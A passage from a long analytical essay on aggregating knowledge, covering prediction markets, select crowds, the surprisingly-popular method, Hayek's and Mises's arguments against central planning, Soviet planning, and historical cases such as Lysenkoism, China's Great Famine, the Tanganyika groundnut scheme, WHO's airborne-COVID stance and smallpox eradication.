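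Other winners knew something the public could not. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir describe six new accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran hours before it happened in February 2026. In April, US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. An official who has seen the plan for an air strike is not an expert in Goldman's sense, because knowing the plan won't help him answer new questions.

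Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and went quiet after it. According to Stephanie in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds*, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but on too few events to explain the market's general accuracy. This is a good argument that the accuracy doesn't come from people who bet once on a secret, but it is less convincing about people who learn secrets regularly. Nechepurenko points out that the test can't distinguish a trader who spots mispriced basketball bets from one who repeatedly uses classified information.

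### Polymarket against Wall Street

In September 2025 Polymarket began taking bets on whether companies' earnings would beat the average forecast of professional analysts. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, compared the first two months of prices with the analysts' own later forecasts. They counted a price above 50 cents, or an analyst raising a forecast after the market opened, as a prediction that the company would beat the average. The market was correct for 68% of companies a week before the announcement and 77% a day before. The analysts were correct for 62%.

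Gomez-Cram's article *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* puts the market's accuracy at 78%, while the March 2026 version of the paper puts it at 77%. The paper's 56% figure for analysts is the share of companies they expected to beat the average, not how often they were right.

These results are all less impressive than they sound, because 74% of the companies beat the average. Someone who always answered "beat" would have been right more often than the analysts, more often than the market a week ahead, and only three percentage points less often than the market on the last day, a difference of about nine of the 294 companies.

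The analysts' poor score may also reflect their incentives. Researchers often say that so many companies beat forecasts because analysts keep their forecasts low to please managers. If so, an analyst who lowers her forecast may privately expect the company to beat it. The market's prices had no such bias on average, and they contained information that the analysts' forecasts lacked. Analysts tended to revise their forecasts after prices had moved. When Tesla reported unexpectedly high deliveries in October 2025, the price of a bet on its earnings rose from 44 to 80 cents within an hour. Analysts revised their forecasts later, but Tesla still missed the forecast.

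### Choosing the best in advance

A market reveals its best forecasters only through their profits, but an organisation can try to identify them and average their forecasts. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick recommend ranking people by their accuracy on a few recent questions, then averaging the forecasts of the top five or so. This is safer than relying on the top scorer alone, who may not be the best forecaster.

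If 100 people's estimates are typically off by 20 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated errors gives a typical error of about 11 for their average. With the same correlation, the average of five people who are each typically off by 12 is off by about 8. But if a poor selection method picks five people who are each typically off by 18, their average is off by about 12, and it would have been better to ask everyone. In this example, selecting five people is worthwhile only if each is typically off by less than about 16.7.

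Whether an organisation can select forecasters well enough depends on how long their track records are. Suppose one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%. After ten questions, the worse forecaster has the better record 24% of the time, and the two are tied 17% of the time. After 100 questions, the worse one is ahead about 6% of the time.

Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, had much longer records. They studied fantasy football, in which people choose real players from the English Premier League and score points when those players do well. They collected past scores for about 2.5 million participants and the weekly choices of 100,000 of them. Each week a participant names one player as captain, whose points count double, so the researchers could treat each choice of captain as a vote.

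A player's number of past seasons and average rank together explained 23% of the variation in scores the next season. By the researchers' formula, someone with one season at the 90th percentile should score about 147 points more the next year than someone with one season at the 50th. After six seasons at those ranks, the expected gap is about 212 points, so six good seasons are much better evidence of skill than one.

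Smaller crowds chosen on this basis beat the whole crowd. The researchers tested them on a season they had not used to choose the members, because it is easy to find a group that did well once the results are known. Many participants would also have done better by copying one person with a good record. Luck still mattered a lot, and lasting skill is easier to find in a game with the same rules every year than in politics.

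*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and recommended that managers use small, select crowds. An organisation could therefore find its best forecasters by scoring people's forecasts in an ordinary survey instead of running a market.

Including everyone can make a crowd of AI forecasters less accurate. The ten best bots nearly matched the professionals in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, and that every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. The weaker bots probably shared some errors, since including them would have done little harm if their errors had cancelled out. Picking the ten by their scores on the same questions could exaggerate their accuracy. In the spring tournament, Metaculus avoided this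 by picking them on separate questions that only bots answered.

### When nobody has a record

Select crowds and markets both depend on questions whose answers eventually become known. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) devised a way to find an informed minority on a single question without using past scores. They ask each person for an answer and for a guess at the percentage of others who will give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

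Suppose 100 people say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes, and the other forty say no because they know it is Canberra. A majority vote gets it wrong. But those who say yes can't see why anyone would disagree, and predict that 80% will say yes. Those who say no know how common the mistake is, so they predict 70%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76% for yes and 24% for no:

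| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76% | 60% |
| No | 24% | 40% |

"No" is more popular than people expected, so the method correctly chooses it. It works here because the people who know the answer also know about the mistake, while those who make the mistake don't realize it. Prelec and colleagues found that the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting in tests on US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices.

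A minority view can be more common than people expect and still be wrong. If 10% of people believe that the moon landings were faked, but the public expects only 5% to say so, the method selects the conspiracy theory. It also can't help when nobody in the group knows the answer. On a disputed political question, a high score might mean that a view is well informed, or only that its supporters have been keeping quiet.

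## Can a central authority gather the knowledge that a society uses?

Somebody has to write down a question before a poll, vote or expert panel can begin. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that much of the knowledge a society uses is never collected this way, because nobody in a central authority would know to ask for it. A railway minister can survey a thousand stationmasters about next year's traffic, but he won't think to ask whether one of them has a siding free on Thursday. If Hayek is right, a government could consult the best experts, combine their answers perfectly and still not know enough to run an economy.

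### Hayek's argument

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) grants that if one mind knew everything about people's wants and the available resources, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But these facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom has a small and often contradictory part of them.

Many of the facts a society uses concern a particular time and place. Hayek's examples include an idle machine, surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and the half-empty tramp steamers that a shipper makes his living by filling. He thinks such local knowledge is just as useful as knowing a better technique. It also goes out of date quickly. When one supplier fails to deliver, a factory keeps running because another steps in at once, and a ministry that waited for reports would act too late.

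Statistics can't convey much of this knowledge either. To add up a country's coal, an official has to ignore differences in quality and location, so a total of 5,000 tonnes may include 2,000 that are cut off by a flooded river. Hayek concludes that decisions that depend on such details must be left to the "man on the spot".

However, the man on the spot knows little about anywhere else, and Hayek thinks prices supply most of the information he lacks. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin then economise on it, without needing to know what happened. Demand for substitutes rises, and so do their prices.

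For example, say tin costs $30 a kilo when the supply falls by 100 tonnes. A cannery, a solder maker and a bearing maker could each manage with up to 100 tonnes less, at a cost of $35, $50 and $90 for every kilo saved. Once the price passes $35, the cannery uses 100 tonnes less and the others carry on as before, at a total cost of $3.5 million. A planner who didn't know these costs and cut everyone equally would impose a cost of about $5.8 million. The planner could ask the firms, but each would have a reason to say that it couldn't spare any tin.

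In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) object that tin users need to know why the price rose. If the miners are on strike, a cannery should wait, but if the mines are running out, it should redesign its cans. They add that firms also respond to quantities. A supermarket changes few prices in a day but sends its warehouse many orders. Both points are right, and they show that Hayek exaggerated how little people need to know beyond the price. But they don't show that a planner could do without local knowledge, since people near the mine tend to be the first to find out whether a strike will last.

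### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when its owner has plenty of time to explain it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, but most can't state the rule they follow, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone to ride. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a machine for blowing light bulbs that Hungary had imported. An identical machine worked well in Germany, but the Hungarian one failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb because its operators lacked the skill of those in Germany.

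Tacit knowledge strengthens Hayek's argument, because a planner can't collect what people are unable to report. But it doesn't always stay tacit. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first say how they recognised infections, but they described the warning signs once researchers asked about particular cases. Cockshott and Cottrell add that firms now store much of their knowledge in designs, software and records, which they can copy and license.

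### Mises, Lange and the planning board

Ludwig von Mises had made a different argument against planning in 1920. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them. The Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* explains that they therefore have no prices that reflect actual conditions, and that without such prices nobody can find the cheapest way to make anything.

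Suppose one design for a bridge needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of work, while another needs 600 tonnes and 90,000 hours. If labour costs $20 an hour and steel $800 a tonne, the first design is cheaper, at $1.8 million against $2.28 million. If steel costs $3,000 a tonne, the second is cheaper, at $3.6 million against $4 million. Even an engineer who knows everything about bridges can't choose between the designs without knowing what the steel is worth in other uses. Mises argued that a planner could have all the technical facts and still lack a unit for comparing them, while Hayek argued that the planner doesn't have the facts.

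According to *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993), Mises accepted that a lone farmer could weigh pasture against hunting without a common unit for comparing them, but thought a complex economy needed one. He rejected hours of labour as this unit because they ignore the scarcity of natural resources and the differences between kinds of work. Cottrell and Cockshott think labour time can be made to work as the unit.

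The Polish economist Oskar Lange tried to supply the missing prices in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). Consumers would still shop freely and workers would choose their jobs, but a planning board would set the prices of machines, materials and other means of production. Managers would treat these prices as fixed, use the cheapest method and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. If managers wanted more steel than there was, the board would raise its price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. The board would arrive by trial and error at the prices that a competitive market would have produced, without first solving the equations.

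Hayek (1940), in *Socialist Calculation III*, allowed that a central board setting prices might work if conditions hardly changed. In a changing economy, he argued, the board would always be late, because it would have to collect reports, check them and notify every manager before a new price took effect. It would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, so a local shortage would not affect the price and nobody would have a reason to pay extra to relieve it. Ships, buildings and much machinery are made to order, so there is no standard product to price.

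His best objection is that Lange's managers are supposed to use the cheapest method of production, but somebody has to discover that method, and it may change from day to day. In a market, an outsider who thinks she can make something for less can find out by trying to undercut the existing firms. Under Lange's scheme, she would first have to persuade the board, which would have to judge her idea before anybody had tried it.

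Kowalik (1987) recounts in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange promised to reply that autumn but did not do so for a quarter of a century. By then his views had moved towards a mixed economy. In his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market", Lange argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, while markets find the answer by trial and error, through booms and slumps. He admitted that some problems would be too large for any computer. But his reply addressed the difficulty of solving the equations, whereas Hayek's main objection was that nobody could supply the right numbers to put in them. H. D. Dickinson, another socialist economist, had already given up a similar plan because the data kept changing.

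### What a state leaves out when it measures

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials can't tax, conscript or manage what they can't record, so they simplify it, for instance by giving people fixed surnames and standardising weights. He argued that they sometimes then remake the world to match their records.

Scott's opening example is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so their foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree would yield at each age. They then planted forests to suit the calculation, setting Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows and clearing the undergrowth. Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the accounts.

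The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because the old mixed forest had built up the soil. The second did much worse. Scott cites an estimate that yields fell by 20% to 30% over two or three generations. Pests that fed on spruce spread easily, storms felled trees of the same height together, and foresters had to put out boxes for the birds that had once nested in hollow trees.

The villagers knew what they had lost, which fits Hayek's argument. But they may not have known how the undergrowth fed the soil, and perhaps nobody did. So the falling yields are better evidence that it is dangerous to apply one untested idea to a whole region than that the state ignored existing knowledge. A private landowner seeking timber profits could have made the same mistake, and Scott says that large-scale capitalism simplifies things as much as states do.

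### How Soviet planning worked

From 1928 the Soviet Union ran its economy mainly by setting quantities, and it did not use Lange's scheme. *The Role of Prices in a Socialist Economy* describes this kind of planning, in which officials drew up material balances and broke them down into orders for individual plants, while prices were little more than a form of cost accounting.

A material balance compares the expected supply of a product with its planned use. Suppose there will be 110 tonnes of steel but users need 120. The planner orders another 10 tonnes. If each tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal, the mines must produce 8 more tonnes, and if each tonne of coal uses up 0.05 tonnes of steel in props and tools, the mills must make a further 0.4 tonnes, which takes more coal. In total, the extra output needed is about 10.4 tonnes of steel and 8.3 tonnes of coal. With thousands of products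 and little time, Soviet planners could trace only a few of these effects, and often closed a gap by cutting deliveries to low-priority users such as makers of consumer goods.

The balances also had to lump products together. Alec Nove, a historian of the Soviet economy, put the number of distinct products at about 12 million, counting every size and type, while the plans covered roughly 50,000 categories. An average category contained some 240 products, and a factory could meet its target with the wrong ones. Factories made sheet glass too thick when the target was in tonnes, and a target in square metres would have rewarded making it too thin. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because their targets were also in tonnes.

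Managers also misled the planners. Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) and found that they routinely hid spare capacity. If a factory that could make 120 tractors admitted it, its target would rise to 120, and one late delivery would cost the manager his bonus. It was safer to claim a limit of 100 and make 102. Some officials invented output instead. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Uzbekistan reported huge amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it. (False harvest reports did far more harm during China's Great Leap Forward.)

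### Would honest managers have been enough?

These stories mix failures of incentive with failures of knowledge. If every manager had been honest and wanted the plan to succeed, nobody would have hidden capacity or reported cotton that did not exist. The chandeliers would have been lighter, since their makers knew what customers wanted. But a glass factory would still not have known whether a building site 2,000 kilometres away needed thick or thin panes that month, and honest reports from millions of people would still have arrived late and in categories that were too broad.

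Hayek drew the same distinction in 1940, when he assumed that socialist managers would be as able and as keen to cut costs as capitalist ones. He still expected them to avoid risks that they couldn't justify on paper, because their careers would depend more on proving to the board that each decision had been reasonable than on whether it turned out well. In practice, the centre's poor knowledge also makes bad incentives worse, because managers can only hide what the centre can't see for itself.

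The Soviet record on growth is mixed. Gur Ofer's survey *Soviet Economic Growth* (1987), which relied heavily on CIA estimates, put growth at more than 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s but only about 2% in the early 1980s. Productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rose by about 1.5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and then stopped rising. Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that Soviet growth up to about 1970 was fast compared with that of most countries that started out equally poor. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world once they allowed for how much the country invested.

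This pattern fits Hayek's argument fairly well. Planners could move millions of people from farms into steelworks and copy machines that already existed abroad, which required little local knowledge. They did worse once growth depended on finding better methods. But weak incentives to innovate would produce the same pattern, so the growth figures aren't evidence for one explanation over the other. Productivity growth may not even have fallen. Easterly and Fischer could explain the slowdown in economic growth with steady productivity growth, if it was unusually hard to replace workers with machines in Soviet industry.

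In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), Cottrell and Cockshott argue that the Soviet Union used one flawed kind of planning and that its collapse doesn't rule out others. Their argument is fair, but supporters of a new kind of planning still have to explain where its data would come from.

### Firms and computers that plan

Big companies already plan on a large scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, so that managers there could see what each store sold and decide what it should stock. In the same decade, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Cockshott and Cottrell cite SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, which gathered knowledge about empty seats much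 like that of Hayek's shipper.

These cases show that central offices can collect some local knowledge, and that Hayek underestimated how much. But Walmart plans inside a market. It can look up what land, lorries and soap cost and compare itself with rivals, and it can lose customers if it stocks the wrong things. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult, and its customers could not shop elsewhere.

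Cottrell and Cockshott claimed in 1993 that computers could already handle the calculations for a whole economy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) largely accepts this, estimating that a very fast computer might solve a problem of size ten billion in about six days. It objects that people form some of their knowledge only by choosing under a real constraint. A family may not know whether it prefers a bigger kitchen or a shorter commute until it has to give one up. A planner could make people pay for what they say they want, but that would reinvent prices. The argument is weaker against Lange, who kept markets for consumer goods, than against a plan that abolished those markets too.

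Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think artificial intelligence could weaken both of Hayek's obstacles, by turning tacit knowledge into data that can be moved and by letting headquarters process more of it. In their model, central control is sure to be more efficient if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of local managers and K is the number whose assets headquarters can handle. Central direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the unmultiplied value that she could achieve alone. With 100 managers and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle only 20 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle them all. This assumes that local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, the model implies that assets are better left with the local managers, as Hayek would recommend.

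In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that headquarters have tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI made that knowledge available to everyone, the owner of a single restaurant might no longer need to be part of a chain. He also doubts that we can learn much about socialism from a model of firms.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computational planner with a simulated market in ten artificial economies. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner, which could use the full table of what each industry needs from the others, while the market's firms could not. The planner therefore started with much of the knowledge that Hayek said it would lack. In a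 typical run, 41% of industries also had no firms.

### What a central authority can know

A central authority can gather scattered knowledge when it knows what to ask and has a good procedure for asking. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives elections and sealed-bid auctions as examples. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $500 can't gain by bidding more or less than that, so the auctioneer learns what the painting is worth to each bidder. But the auctioneer can ask for bids only after somebody has decided to sell the painting.

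Prices also leave out harm to people outside the sale. If a power station's smoke gives its neighbours asthma, neither the station nor its customers pay for it, so its electricity looks cheaper than it is. The neighbours know they are coughing but may not know why. Finding out takes measurements from many places and some medical science, and a central body has the advantage in this. Scott himself notes that the US Centers for Disease Control identified AIDS from reports by scattered hospitals that each saw only a few cases.

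Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that somebody has to choose them. His argument is about knowledge of particular circumstances, so it doesn't imply that the public understands viruses better than virologists do. Virologists can work out which vaccine is effective, but they won't know that the clinic in one village is empty on market day.

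Some policies use both scientific knowledge and knowledge of local circumstances. In 1990 the United States set a national limit on power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and let the stations trade permits to emit it. Scientists could help the government judge how much sulphur was too much. Each station then decided whether to clean its smoke, burn different coal or buy permits from another station, and officials didn't need to know which option was cheapest for each one.

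## What happened when authorities claimed to know better than everyone else?

The American officials who capped sulphur dioxide set one limit and let the operators of each power station decide how to meet it. Other authorities have made the whole decision themselves, sometimes against the advice of people who knew more. Such cases can be compared by what the authority claimed to know, who knew otherwise, whether those people could get the mistake corrected, and what happened in the end.

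### Lysenko and the geneticists

In the late 1920s Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promised the Soviet government much bigger harvests. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and hard frosts can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the seed and sowing it in spring instead, a technique called vernalization. He also believed the treatment changed the plants' heredity, which geneticists already knew was false.

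*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that researchers in several countries had studied vernalization before Lysenko without seeing higher yields. In November 1929, four Soviet specialists called it promising in a farming newspaper but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The government ignored this advice and ordered farms to start using vernalization in 1931. By 1935 the method had proved to need far too much labour, and it could stop seeds from germinating.

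Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences on false charges. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had helped Lysenko at a minister's request. Lysenko and an ally denounced him in 1939, the police arrested him in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

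Some biologists kept criticising Lysenko until August 1948, when he told a meeting of the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Only eight of the 56 speakers had defended genetics, and seven of those eight later recanted. That autumn universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Lysenko was meanwhile promising Stalin 15,000 kilos of wheat per hectare, about twenty times the usual yield.

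It is hard to say how much Lysenko reduced Soviet grain harvests, because collectivisation, drought and war were damaging them in the same years. Some breeders limited the harm by deceiving him. Pavel Luk'ianenko used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but told the 1948 meeting that he had followed Lysenko's school. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko's control of biology, but genetics returned to the curriculum only after Lysenko's patron, Nikita Khrushchev, lost power in 1964.

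The experts in the Lysenko case were mostly the people he persecuted, though it is often cited as a warning against trusting experts. By Goldman's definition, Lysenko was at best a reputational expert, and his reputation came from politicians. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the party also planned a meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped the idea because it needed nuclear research. If a bomb had failed to explode, the party would have struggled to keep blaming saboteurs for twenty years.

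### The Great Leap Forward

Lysenko denied that plants of the same species compete, and his ideas spread to China. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise rapidly. Officials told farmers to plough extremely deep and to sow seed several times as densely as usual. Farmers knew that crowded seedlings choke each other, but they no longer decided what to plant.

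Local officials competed to report record harvests, and some moved ripe rice from several fields into one to impress visitors. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later reduced the figure to 200 million. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of "right opportunists". As a result, any official who reported a shortage when the state collected its grain that autumn was taking a serious risk.

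Estimates of deaths in China's famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. Rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day left, and Meng and colleagues estimate that they needed 804 to stay alive. That estimate may be too low, but the average was also above the 1,871 calories that they allow for heavy labour and healthy children.

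So the food must have been distributed very unevenly. Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more grain per person, which did not happen in other years. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state set its quotas. It fixed them in advance from past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and couldn't easily change them when a harvest failed.

Suppose that two regions have equal populations, and that the plan leaves each person 250 kilos of grain a year. Region A expects to grow 500 kilos per person and region B 300, so the state's quotas are 250 and 50. Then both harvests fall by 35%:

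| Region | Expected harvest | Fixed quota | Actual harvest | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 kg | 250 kg | 325 kg | 75 kg |
| B | 300 kg | 50 kg | 195 kg | 145 kg |

A person needs 804 calories a day to survive, or about 82 kilos of grain a year. People in region A starve, although the average of 110 kilos per person would keep everyone alive. If the state had set the quotas after the harvest, it could have taken the same total and left 110 kilos per person in each region.

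Officials had falsified harvest figures, so the researchers also estimated production from weather, land and population. They roughly calculated that the rigid quotas explain 32% to 43% of the deaths. Another study, by Kung and Chen, attributes about 16% to the political zeal of provincial leaders. False reports therefore made the famine worse, but the quotas would have taken too much from some regions even if every official had been honest.

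The state had also stopped people from protecting themselves. It had banned private grain stores and private trade and kept peasants from leaving their villages. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not begin a systematic response until that summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside and allowing families to cook and store their own food again.

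### Peanuts in Tanganyika

In 1946 Britain was short of cooking fat, and its Labour government considered growing groundnuts, or peanuts, on a huge scale in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania. It sent a mission led by an agronomist who had worked there for eighteen years. According to Rizzo's *What Was Left of the Groundnut Scheme?* (2006), the mission approved the plan after nine weeks, mostly spent flying over the bush. Esselborn adds that the mission enlarged the original proposal to 3.21 million acres, about the size of Connecticut, divided into 107 fields.

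The mission's leader was an expert on the region, but nobody had experience of clearing that much bush with machines. A trial on a few thousand acres would have been cheap. The MERL, a museum of rural life in Reading, blames the failure on poor data and the lack of a pilot scheme. History Today's *Britain Abandons the Groundnuts Scheme* adds that the planners chose the wrong machinery and did not allow for the soil, the rainfall or local traditions.

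Westcott reports that by the time the government gave up in 1950, it had spent £36 million instead of the planned £24 million and exported almost no groundnuts. The Royal African Society's *Developing African agriculture* notes that the largest site, at Kongwa, then went back to cattle grazing, which the Wagogo people had used it for before the British arrived. The Wagogo had good reason to think the land suited cattle better than crops, but they had no say in the scheme.

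British voters and newspapers did have a say, and the opposition attacked the scheme in Parliament until the government dropped it. The scheme lost the equivalent of more than £1 billion in today's money. The disaster was still small compared with the Chinese one, partly because the scheme used only some of Tanganyika's land, and farmers elsewhere kept growing what they liked.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

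On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) said on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and labelled this a fact. It said the virus spread mainly on surfaces and in droplets that soon fell to the ground. People could guard against that kind of spread by washing their hands and keeping a metre or two apart, but if the virus floats in the air, they also need open windows, good masks and less time in crowded rooms.

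Physicists and engineers who studied airborne particles knew otherwise. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reports that 36 experts petitioned WHO on 1 April. WHO staff replied two weeks later that airborne spread was mainly limited to procedures such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. In July, 238 scientists published an open letter. A member of WHO's expert committee dismissed most of them as "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies".

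Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the mistake to 1910. The American health official Charles Chapin was fighting the old belief that foul air caused most diseases, and persuaded his profession that infection through the air was very unlikely. Later researchers saw that most people caught respiratory diseases at close range and took this as evidence that droplets spread them. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so the observation fits both theories.

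WHO's committee shared this bias. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) found that most of its members were hospital doctors who specialised in infectious diseases and placed great weight on randomised trials. A larger committee of similar doctors would probably have reached the same answer. The members didn't have to follow a senior colleague, as people do when a panel herds, because they had all learned the same thing in training.

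WHO changed its position gradually. It accepted in July 2020 that airborne spread was possible, promoted ventilation that November, and called aerosols important in April 2021. It did not clearly describe the virus as airborne at both short and long range until December 2021, on one of its web pages. Soumya Swaminathan, its departing chief scientist, later said that it should have acted much earlier on the available evidence, according to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made*.

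Most of the published criticism comes from people who had argued the other side, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also concluded that Britain's first guidance for hospitals was flawed because it had not properly considered airborne spread. Nobody has a good estimate of how many infections the delay caused. Japan's advisers were warning people to avoid closed, crowded and close-contact settings by 9 March 2020, before the evidence was conclusive. Japan had far fewer deaths than Western countries, but it also traced contacts thoroughly and encouraged people to wear masks, so the warning can't be the only reason.

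WHO's caution was understandable. Sandman (2022), in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge*, points out that WHO sees its job as certifying what most experts believe, and that critics had accused it of exaggerating the swine flu pandemic of 2009. But a body that waits for a consensus should be quick to announce that the consensus has changed. When WHO drafted six guidelines in 2005 on communicating during outbreaks, its member states adopted five and rejected the one about acknowledging mistakes and apologising for them.

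### Changing the plan against smallpox

WHO also led one of the greatest successes in public health. When it intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was killing up to two million people a year. WHO's main plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of every country's population, in the hope that the virus would run out of people to infect.

Mass vaccination against smallpox worked in some countries and failed in others. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes a 1969 survey in Central Java, which found that more than 95% of the province's 23 million people had been vaccinated. Yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among unvaccinated people. Five per cent of 23 million is more than a million people, and if they live near one another, the virus can spread among them almost as if nobody had been vaccinated. WHO's expert committee responded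 by asking countries to aim for 100%, which critics called impossible. Vaccinators tried to raise their totals by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly, which did not protect the people who were still unvaccinated.

William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, had found a better method, in which his team looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. Suppose a district of 100,000 people has ten infected households, each in contact with 200 other people. Vaccinating 80% of the district takes 80,000 doses and may still miss some of those contacts, while vaccinating all the contacts takes about 2,000. The method suits smallpox because the rash is easy to recognise and the vaccine can still protect someone in the first few days after exposure.

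Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls that the campaign in West and Central Africa switched to this strategy a year and a half after it began, and still eliminated smallpox there on time and under budget. "We didn't know how to eradicate smallpox when the eradication effort began," he writes. According to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, WHO's 1966 plan already included parts of this strategy, such as weekly case reports and the vaccination of contacts, so the field results mainly changed the priorities.

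The head of the global programme, D. A. Henderson, adopted Foege's strategy and promoted it elsewhere. According to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, he also made zero cases the campaign's goal, shifting attention from the number of vaccinations. Counting cases was a better measure, because vaccinating the same child twice raises the number of vaccinations without reducing the number of cases. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

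Experts ran the project to eradicate smallpox from start to finish. Villagers helped find cases, but no crowd would have discovered the vaccine or the strategy. The expert committee was wrong about what to do next, and an expert working in the field could show this because cases were falling.

### Central banks and inflation

Central banks are the clearest example of democracies deliberately giving power to experts. Many governments let a central bank set interest rates without asking ministers. The usual argument for this is mainly about incentives. A government can cut interest rates before an election, enjoy the extra growth and leave its successor with the inflation. Once people expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the growth.

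*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent. Countries with more independent banks did not seem to have slower growth or higher unemployment.

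This is suggestive, but 16 countries are a small sample, and Germans may have had both an independent bank and low inflation because they hated inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a financial industry that opposes inflation produces both, and that independence has little effect by itself. Klomp and de Haan published two studies in 2010. In one, they combined earlier results and found that independence lowers inflation, even after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. In the other, they used data from more than 100 countries and found no general effect, only a significant one in a minority of them.

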